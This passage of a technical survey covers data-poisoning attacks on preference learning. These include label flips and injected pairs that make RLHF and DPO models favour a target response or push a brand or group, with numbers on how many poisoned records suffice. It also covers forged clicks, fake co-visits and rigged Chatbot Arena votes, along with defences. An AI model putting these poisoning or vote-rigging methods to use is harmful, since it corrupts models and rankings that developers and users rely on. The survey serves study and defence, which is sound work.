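The first method is a relaxation like those for votes and ratings. It lets each flip be any value between −1 and 1, uses the calculation behind influence functions to estimate how each flip would change the target's lead over the average response, and then flips the labels with the largest values, up to the budget. The calculation assumes a trained model whose loss gradient is zero, but the printed algorithm applies it to several randomly initialised networks and averages the results. Wu and colleagues report that this tended to work better than starting from a trained network, so the theory doesn't fully explain the method's success.

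The second approach is much simpler. It finds the pairs whose losing response most resembles the target and flips their labels, so that responses like the target now win. It needs no gradients and was the only practical approach for a reward model built on LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. On a dataset of 30,000 pairs about harmful responses, flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, was enough for a 100% success rate. The target was the response that the clean model scored lowest.

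Much of this depends on the dataset, which contains many identical or nearly identical responses. The attacker can therefore flip the labels for a whole cluster around the target, leaving little other evidence about what such a response should score. The result also comes from a single run. In simulated robot control, where each outcome is different, flipping 10% of the labels gave a success rate of about 90% in one environment and just over 50% in two others.

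The attack also affected the language model trained with the poisoned rewards. The clean model gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time, but this model gave it 93% of the time after 1% of labels were flipped and 99% after 5%.

### Injecting new pairs

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, made a language model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They had another model write replies that mention the subject in the desired tone, and injected three kinds of pair:

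- the new reply beats a reply that lost in the original data;
- the new reply beats one that mentions the subject in the opposite tone;
- a losing reply from the original data beats the one in the opposite tone.

They added 2,000 pairs to 44,000 from HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and unhelpful chatbot replies, an increase of 4.6%. They also added 3,500 pairs to 349,000 from Stanford Human Preferences, which takes its preferences from Reddit votes, an increase of 1%.

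The poisoned reward models were as accurate on clean test pairs as the clean models, about 72% on both datasets. But when comparing a poisoned reply with the reply that people had originally preferred, they ranked the poisoned one higher 88% of the time on HH-RLHF and 90% on the Reddit data, up from 22% and 65% for the clean models. On the Reddit data, the poisoned replies had an advantage even before the attack, perhaps because they were generated by a language model and were more carefully worded than the average Reddit user's writing.

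The language model then went through three rounds of training. In each round it wrote 32 replies to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on the picks. Baumgärtner and colleagues called an attack successful if the share of top-ranked replies with the attacker's message kept rising and reached 10%. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Positive messages appeared in at least 95% of replies in ten of the twelve cases, while negative messages were harder to instil.

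The attack is hard to detect from the reward model's accuracy, but people would soon notice a finished model that praises Coca-Cola in answer to nearly every question. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to restrict the message to certain prompts, which the paper leaves to future work.

### How many added preferences it takes

These experiments show that particular attacks worked, but not how many records an attacker needs in general. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study the minimum. A policy is the rule that gives each possible response its probability. The attacker picks a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and looks for the smallest set of new preferences $D$ that makes the trained policy land within a distance $\epsilon$ of it:

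$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \pi^\dagger - \pi(\bar D\cup D)\rVert_1 \le \epsilon,$$

where $\bar D$ is the existing data. The paper covers two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, first fits a reward model and then trains the policy to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the preferences without a separate reward model.

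The DPO case is easiest to follow with log-linear policies, in which a response's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi}$ for a vector $\psi$ of features. Let $\delta_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let $u$ be the distance the parameters have moved from a reference policy. The DPO loss is then

$$\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-\beta\,\delta_i\cdot u}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert u\rVert^2 ,$$

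where $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are settings of the training. This is the pairwise logistic loss of a linear ranker plus a penalty for straying from the reference.

A short calculation gives a lower bound. At the minimum the gradient is zero, and taking its inner product with $u$ gives

$$\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{x_i}{1+e^{x_i}}, \qquad x_i = \beta\,\delta_i\cdot u .$$

Each term on the right is at most 0.278, whatever pair the attacker writes. With no existing data, the attacker therefore needs at least $3.6\,\lambda\lVert u\rVert^2$ pairs to reach a target at distance $\lVert u\rVert$. Nika and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned pairs needed to attack DPO depends on the squared size of the parameters.

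Existing data can greatly increase the number of pairs an attacker must add. An honest pair with $x_i=-3$, which conflicts with the target policy, contributes −2.86 to the sum, and the attacker needs at least eleven added pairs to cancel it. If the honest data conflict with the target policy on average, the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. Flipping that one pair would change its contribution from −2.86 to 0.14, which is as much as eleven added pairs can do. In a least-squares poll, by comparison, a flip has the same effect as only two added votes.

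Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO stays closer to the reference policy than RLHF does, and that this difference grows with the target's distance from the reference. They assume that the attacker has full knowledge and can write a response with any desired difference in features. Real text limits the possible differences, so a real attacker may need more pairs than the theory implies.

### Choosing which labels to flip

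*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses flips for the same log-linear version of DPO. As in *RLHFPoison*, a flip changes the loss by the score gap, which here is $\beta\,\delta_i\cdot u$. The gap is linear in $u$, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector $v_i=\beta\delta_i$ whatever the current parameters are.

That removes the retraining from the two-level problem. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. The poisoned data will train the model to exactly that policy if the chosen shifts add up to $-g^\dagger$. With $x_i=1$ for a flipped label and 0 otherwise, and the $v_i$ as the columns of a matrix $V$, the attacker solves

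$$\min_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\ \sum_i x_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \lVert Vx+g^\dagger\rVert_2\le\varepsilon .$$

Even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard in general. If every response's feature vector has length at most 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so an exact attack needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips.

Yang and colleagues propose two methods. The greedy one repeatedly picks the flip whose shift best matches the direction of what remains of $-g^\dagger$, then subtracts that shift from the remainder. It works when the shifts point in very different directions, but otherwise it can miss the best combination. Suppose the attacker needs a total shift of $(1,1)$ and the available flips give $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The first two add up to exactly $(1,1)$, but the greedy method starts with the third because its direction is closest to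 that of $(1,1)$. It then adds the first and ends up 0.63 away from the target.

The printed algorithm also ignores the sign of the match, so it can choose a flip that points directly away from the goal. Such a flip makes the result worse because it can't be applied in reverse. Requiring a positive match would fix this without affecting the paper's guarantee.

The other method treats the problem as a search for a nearby point in a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of the $v_i$. An ordinary lattice search might suggest flipping a label five times or minus three times. To discourage this, Yang and colleagues minimise

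$$\lVert Vz+g^\dagger\rVert_2^2+M^2\lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

over whole numbers $z_i$, using standard approximate lattice algorithms, and then cut any value outside the range back to 0 or 1. The constant $M$ has to be large enough to rule out large coefficients, but small enough that the search doesn't save on the penalty by leaving out flips that it needs.

The paper proves a sufficient condition for each requirement, but the two conditions can't both hold for an exact attack. Let $B$ be the length of the longest $v_i$. Dropping one flip from a perfect solution leaves an error of at most $B$, so the second condition requires $M<B$. For a solution with $K$ flips, the first requires $M\ge B(\sqrt K+\sqrt{K+3})/3$, which is never less than $B$. In the experiments, the first condition required $M$ to be at least 1.69 on synthetic data and 6.72 on real data, while the second allowed at most 0.68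 and 1.32. The method still found the right flips at small $M$, so the first condition is much stricter than necessary.

### Results of the label-flip attack

The experiments on real data used pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 768 features computed by a small language model. Yang and colleagues picked some labels at random, calculated the policy that flipping them would produce, and tested whether each method could recover the flips from that policy. The lattice method searched 50 pairs for seven flips and recovered them almost perfectly at small $M$. The greedy method searched 401 pairs for ten flips, and did better when the pairs were selected to point in different directions. On a problem that both solved, the lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method took 0.00014 seconds.

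These tests are easier than they look because none of them, synthetic or real, had more pairs than features. In that case, unless some of the $v_i$ are linearly dependent, the equation $Vx=-g^\dagger$ has only one solution, even if fractions are allowed, and ordinary linear algebra can find it. The problem is hard when a dataset has many more pairs than features, as the full set of 20,000 pairs does.

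Linear programming would be a natural method for that case. If the attacker allows fractional flips between 0 and 1 and minimises their total, then whenever an optimal solution exists, there is one with no more fractional labels than features. With 768 features and 20,000 pairs, at most 768 labels would need rounding.

The effect on the trained policy is also less clear than the recovery of the flips. Yang and colleagues report that the seven recovered flips moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one, compared with a distance of only 0.012 between the attacked policy and the target. But the distance to the target hardly changed when the lattice method stopped finding the right flips, so a small distance is not evidence that the attack succeeded. Seven flips in 50 pairs is also 14% of the data, far more than Wu and colleagues' 0.3%.

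All the targets were reachable by construction. An attacker with a harmful policy in mind would first have to find out whether any set of flips leads to it. Neural networks pose a further obstacle because a flip's effect on the gradient changes during training.

### Defences for preference data

Preferences are subjective, so a false label may just look like an unusual opinion. Wu and colleagues tested several defences designed for other poisoning attacks. None worked consistently, and on the harmful-response data the attack remained almost 100% successful.

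Filtering out the pairs that the trained model fits worst can backfire. In *Best-of-Venom*, the poisoned model on HH-RLHF agreed with 72% of clean test pairs but with over 90% of test pairs of the first two injected kinds. Such a filter would mostly remove genuine preferences that differ from the model's and keep the poisoned pairs.

Contradictions can be used to recover the true preferences in some polls, but preference datasets often lack the necessary comparisons. The cycle test for corrupted Bradley–Terry results needs at least three items that people have compared with one another. In HH-RLHF, each record compares two responses to one prompt, so there is usually no cycle to check. The same theory also requires uncorrupted comparisons to outnumber corrupted ones across every division of the items, which is impossible if the only comparison between two responses is false. The Reddit data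 have about nine pairs per prompt. If A beats B and B beats C, flipping A's win over C creates a contradiction that an operator could find, but flipping A's win over B only swaps two neighbours in the ranking and creates no contradiction.

Screening for features of the text is more likely to catch injected pairs. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider detection ineffective because each poisoned reply closely resembles the original it was based on, but the replies are conspicuous as a group. Their attack on HH-RLHF adds 1,500 winning replies that name the same brand or group, and a simple count of names in winning and losing replies would probably reveal it. A similar comparison of lengths could show that longer answers had suddenly started to win. Such checks would miss an attack spread over many wordings or one that used a feature nobody thought to count, and a few dozen flipped labels among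 near-identical responses might not change any total noticeably.

Baumgärtner and colleagues instead recommend using different data sources for the reward model and for the language model's first round of training. When a clean reward model ranked a poisoned language model's replies, it chose few with the planted message early in training, but it did choose them once most of the available replies contained the message. The test did not continue training on the reward model's choices. The defence also assumes that at least one of the two sources is clean.

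Yang and colleagues offer a guarantee for log-linear DPO. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two of the shifts $v_i$. No attack with $K$ flips can bring the gradient at the target within $\varepsilon$ of zero if

$$\big(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2-\varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

For ten flips and $\mu=0.26$, as in the more varied subset, this protects any target whose gradient exceeds $5.8B$ by more than $\varepsilon$. In the random subset, where $\mu=0.81$, the threshold rises to $9.1B$, close to the $10B$ threshold that holds for any data. A single pair of near-duplicate records is enough to push $\mu$ towards 1. The guarantee covers one target at a time, so the operator also has to know which policy the attacker is aiming for.

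## Evidence from deployed systems

On a live site, an attacker doesn't know how the operator weighs, filters or delays the data, and the operator can respond to the attack. A convincing test has to show that someone planted data, that the ranking changed, and that the planted data caused the change. Few published tests show all three. Researchers ran most of those that do, but a competitor of the operator ran the best-known one.

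### Planted clicks in Bing

In December 2010, Google planted clicks to find out whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was learning from Google's results. Danny Sullivan of Search Engine Land (2011) first reported the test in *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*. Google's engineers had noticed that Bing found the right page for some rare misspellings. A search for "torsoraphy", for example, brought up the Wikipedia article on tarsorrhaphy, an eyelid operation, even though Bing had not corrected the spelling. In October 2010, the two engines' top ten results also began to overlap more. Google suspected that Internet Explorer was sending users' Google searches and clicks to Microsoft.

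To test this, Google invented about 100 queries that hardly anyone would type and that returned few or no results on Google or Bing. It then forced an unrelated page to the top of its own results for each query. According to Google's account, quoted in CBS News' *Hiybbprqag?*, the planted page did not contain the query and no link to the page used it. Bing therefore had no independent reason to return that page.

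Starting on December 17, about 20 engineers entered the queries on Google at home and clicked the planted results, using Internet Explorer with the Bing toolbar and the Suggested Sites feature. By December 31, some of the planted pages had appeared in Bing, and Google counted seven to nine of them, depending on when it checked. For example, a search for "hiybbprqag" returned a page about seating at a Los Angeles theatre.

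Microsoft vice president Harry Shum replied in Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011), calling the test a "spy-novelesque stunt" that produced "extreme outliers in tail query ranking" (tail queries are very rare ones). A day later, Yusuf Mehdi issued a second reply for Microsoft, Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011), in which he denied that Bing copied competitors' results and described the test as click fraud. Both men confirmed that Bing used the browsing records of customers who had agreed to share them, as one of more than 1,000 inputs. Google and Microsoft therefore agreed that clicks on Google could affect Bing, although they disagreed about whether this was copying.

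The evidence that the clicks caused the change is strong because the queries were meaningless. The published accounts don't mention control queries, for which Google planted a page but nobody clicked it. Microsoft's explanation partly fills that gap. The accounts also omit the number of clicks per query, so the test doesn't show how many clicks an attacker would need.

It also isn't clear that the clicks changed Bing's scoring function. Shum described the click data as part of the "signals and features" that the ranking algorithm uses. If clicks are a feature, planting them raises that feature's value for one page and one query but leaves the scoring function unchanged. A shift in the rankings for other queries would be evidence that the function had changed, but neither company reported one. The Bing test therefore proves that planted behavioural data can change a live search engine's results,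 but not that such data can alter the ranking model through retraining.

### How much the clicks counted

In Sullivan's follow-up article, *Bing: Why Google's Wrong In Its Accusations*, Shum and Stefan Weitz, Bing's director, said that Bing recorded searches on many sites, including Amazon and eBay, and treated the next page a person visited as a possible answer to the search. They said Bing had no separate signal for Google, although many of the searches came from there.

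For a common query such as "movies", Bing had plenty of other evidence, including the words on a page and the links pointing to it. For a rare query it had much less, so the browsing data could count for more. Even for the invented queries, where it had nothing else, Bing used the data less than a tenth of the time. Microsoft said this was because a single signal might not give the algorithm enough confidence.

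Bing also used clicks on its own results, and could move a page down if it received fewer clicks than expected or up if it received more. As with Joachims and colleagues' correction for position bias, a forged click low on the list could therefore have more effect than one at the top, unless Bing filtered it out.

After the test, Weitz said that Bing would keep using the signal unless it harmed relevance. Mintz (2011) notes in *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results* that Microsoft's technology also powered Yahoo searches in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Mexico, so a successful attack on Bing could have affected those searches too.

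### Fake visits on five commercial sites

Many sites recommend items with a list such as "people who viewed this also viewed". *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) reports attacks on these lists on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. A script visits a target item and another item, called the anchor, in the same session. If this happens often enough, the target appears in the anchor's list.

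According to a description that Google published, YouTube scored the similarity of videos $i$ and $j$ as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{w_i w_j},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people watched both in one session, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their total views. For a given anchor $i$, this amounts to ranking the other videos by $w_{ij}/w_j$, the number of shared views as a proportion of each video's own views. A video with 50 shared views out of 1,000 scores higher than one with 100 out of 10,000. The formula therefore favours obscure videos, and YouTube excluded those with very few views.

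The formula has no weights to train, so fake visits change the counts rather than a learned rule. But all users share the counts, so the attack changes what everyone sees.

On each site, Yang, Gong and Cai picked 20 items to promote and 20 to push out of the lists of other items, called anchors. They spent about a week estimating what they couldn't observe, then attacked for three weeks. On YouTube they made about 2,400 fake joint visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 in total. The average promoted video appeared in the lists of more than 200 anchors, which together had over 600,000 views. The lists of more than half the chosen anchors changed as intended, usually after one or two days. The researchers avoided very popular anchors because those needed more fake visits.

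The effects on the other sites were smaller. Promoted restaurants on Yelp appeared in the lists of more than 20 others on average, and promoted people on LinkedIn gained about 15 appearances. On eBay, visits from registered accounts counted much more than anonymous visits, so the researchers had to create ten accounts. Once an item on Amazon sold more than a few copies, the site replaced the item's list of viewed items with one based on purchases. The researchers excluded items whose lists changed this way.

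None of these tests had a comparison group of items that the researchers left alone. This matters little for promotion on YouTube, since a randomly chosen video is unlikely to enter 200 lists in three weeks by chance. It matters more for demotion, because an item can drop out of a list without any attack.

Yang, Gong and Cai reported the attacks to the companies and recommended that sites show a range instead of an exact number of views. Attacks succeeded less often on eBay than on YouTube. The researchers attribute this to eBay's hidden view counts, but the sites also differ in other ways, such as how much they trust anonymous visitors. In the paper's simulations, attackers who could see only the recommendation lists still had almost a third of the effect of attackers who knew all the counts. Recommendation lists based on purchases give stronger protection, and the researchers did not attack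 those because buying the items would have cost too much.

### Polluting one person's results

An attacker can also change the results one person sees without changing the data a site uses for everyone else. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) did this with web pages that made a visitor's browser send searches or video views to another site in the visitor's name. Google, YouTube and Amazon then personalised their results using a partly false history.

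The table shows the results for Google accounts with no previous search history. The short-term attack used the site's response to recent searches. The lasting attack counted as a success only if the page kept its gain through 20 further searches.

| Attack | Original position | Goal | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 2nd to 10th | Any rise | 371 of 846 (44%) |
| Short-term | Second or third page | Reach the first page | 358 of 1,290 (28%) |
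| Lasting | 2nd to 10th | Any rise | 851 of 4,959 (17%) |
| Lasting | Second or third page | Reach the first page | 80 of 11,020 (0.7%) |

The rates for the lasting attack are higher than a single attempt would achieve, because the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and kept the best. Success rates for reaching the top position were also much lower than these averages. The short-term attack moved pages from second to first only 1.1% of the time, but it raised pages in tenth place 63% of the time.

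An existing search history gave users little protection. On ten volunteers' accounts, 97% of the previously successful short-term attacks still worked, as did 78% of the lasting ones. On YouTube, the attack succeeded on every new account and for 14 of 22 volunteers.

These attacks corrupt an input to the ranker without changing its scoring function, so they are not data poisoning in the sense that involves retraining. One part of the YouTube experiment comes closer. Xing and colleagues uploaded two new videos and recruited volunteers to watch one after the other. The videos received only 65 and 68 views, but YouTube then recommended the second to accounts with the first in their history. It did not recommend either video to new accounts without that history. These few views may have been enough to link the videos in YouTube's shared data, but the videos were also on the same channel, which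 could have linked them anyway.

### Attempts are easier to prove than effects

Fake activity is cheap to buy. Xing and colleagues found sellers on online marketplaces charging $15 for 40,000 YouTube views and $30 for 10,000 subscribers. These prices show that a market for manipulation existed, but not that buying views or subscribers improved anyone's ranking.

Under YouTube's published formula, bought views could even make a video less likely to be recommended. If the owner of the video with 50 shared views out of 1,000 buys 40,000 views that are not shared with the anchor, the shared proportion falls from 5% to 0.12%, and the video will probably drop out of the anchor's list. Bought views might still help by lifting a new video above the minimum or by making it look popular to people. To find out which effect is larger, a researcher would have to compare recommendations before and after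 a purchase, ideally using similar videos that received no fake views as controls.

Microsoft described the Google test as a familiar spammers' technique. This suggests that spammers were forging clicks, but Microsoft gave no example of a page that rose in Bing because of forged clicks.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard now called LMArena, lets users type their own prompts and hides the names of the two language models until the user has voted. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, so a false vote is a poisoned training record. The researchers tested all the attacks described here on copies of past votes and cast no manipulated votes on the live site.

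An attacker must first work out which anonymous answer came from the target model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed that, with suitable prompts, a simple classifier that counts the words in an answer could identify a chosen model more than 95% of the time. They then used 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes for the target whenever it seems to be present and otherwise abstains.

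Among the top five models, gaining one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes, and moving from fifth to first took 3,127. Models at the bottom had received fewer votes and were easier to move, so climbing from 129th to 125th took only 381 votes. Pushing the third-placed model down one place took 3,125 votes because it had received more votes than any other model in the top five.

The attacker also has to start many conversations that don't lead to a useful vote. With 129 models, each appears in about 1.6% of pairs if the site picks them evenly, so the climb from fifth to first took 206,000 conversations. The reported vote counts seem too low because they closely match the number of pairs that would contain the target, even though the simulated classifier has a 5% false alarm rate. At that rate, the attacker would mistakenly vote in at least 10,000 of the conversations without the target.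 These extra votes would mostly cancel out, but they would give the operator more suspicious activity to detect.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that votes on every pair, including those without the target model, because a vote against a close rival also helps the target. The attacker identifies both models and casts the vote that helps the target most. With 20,000 new votes, the target rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker manipulated only pairs that included it. The target still rose five or six places when the site never showed it to the attacker.

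These gains assume that the attacker knows which models are in each pair. When half of the pairs stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a trained classifier, the two versions of the method gained five and three places on average. Min and colleagues also tested the classifier on real answers from three models on the live site, and it correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30.

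*Leaderboard Hacking*, from November 2026, tested manipulation on a set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes moved some models up 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose more than ten places. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes.

| Study | Past votes | Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 696 votes | 2nd to 1st |
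| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 3,127 votes | 5th to 1st |
| Min and colleagues | 1.5 million | 20,000 votes, on every pair | About 10 places on average |
| *Leaderboard Hacking* | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 votes | Up to 20 places |

The number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. LMArena's main text leaderboard now has more than five million votes, so if a small gain requires 2% of them, the attacker would need about 100,000. Its coding and search leaderboards are much closer in size to the tested dataset and therefore easier to manipulate.

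An attacker can also use honest votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* added real past votes, but only those on prompts in a language where the target model did well. With votes on Hungarian prompts, one model rose from 33rd to 18th. Every vote reflected somebody's preference, so a filter for dishonest voters would not catch this attack.

### Safeguards on the leaderboard

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August 2024. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting frequency and checks for malicious users, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. It then began adding logins and another test for bots. In January 2025, the site reported that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that none had occurred, because the simulations include attackers who would be hard to notice.

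The safeguards work mainly by making attacks more expensive. Without them, the main cost was about $440 to train the classifier. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that if the site accepted each prompt only once, an attacker would spend about $2.20 per new prompt to retrain the classifier. The 206,000 conversations needed to take a model from fifth to first would then cost over $450,000. But Min and colleagues found that their classifier also worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so an attacker with such a classifier wouldn't have to pay for retraining each time.

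Checks on voting patterns had similar weaknesses:

- A test for voters whose choices differ from those of normal users caught attackers who voted randomly on pairs without the target. It failed when they followed the public ranking on those pairs. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking exposed these attackers too, but also made the leaderboard less useful.
- Suspending users who repeatedly cast the same vote or abstained removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. An attacker who varied the votes could get past this check.
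- Discarding votes for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning still left the stronger attacks with gains of six or seven places. It would also remove many honest votes, since even a model with a 25% chance should win one comparison in four.

To counter attacks that use honest votes on selected prompts, *Leaderboard Hacking* suggests grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. It also recommends limiting how many comparisons users can skip, since an attacker who targets one model has to skip most of them.

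Real elections provide some evidence that people use related tactics when they have something to gain. Kiribati has used the Borda count, which Bradley–Terry fits implicitly follow. *Leaderboard Hacking* cites research that documents strategic voting and the strategic nomination of extra candidates there. The same tactics seem to have been much less effective in Nauru, where a voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on.

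Adding copies of other models raised a model's leaderboard position by as many as 15 places. A version of Nauru's rule for leaderboards, which gives more weight to wins by strong models, reduced that maximum to eight. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change limits the largest gains but does not prevent small ones.
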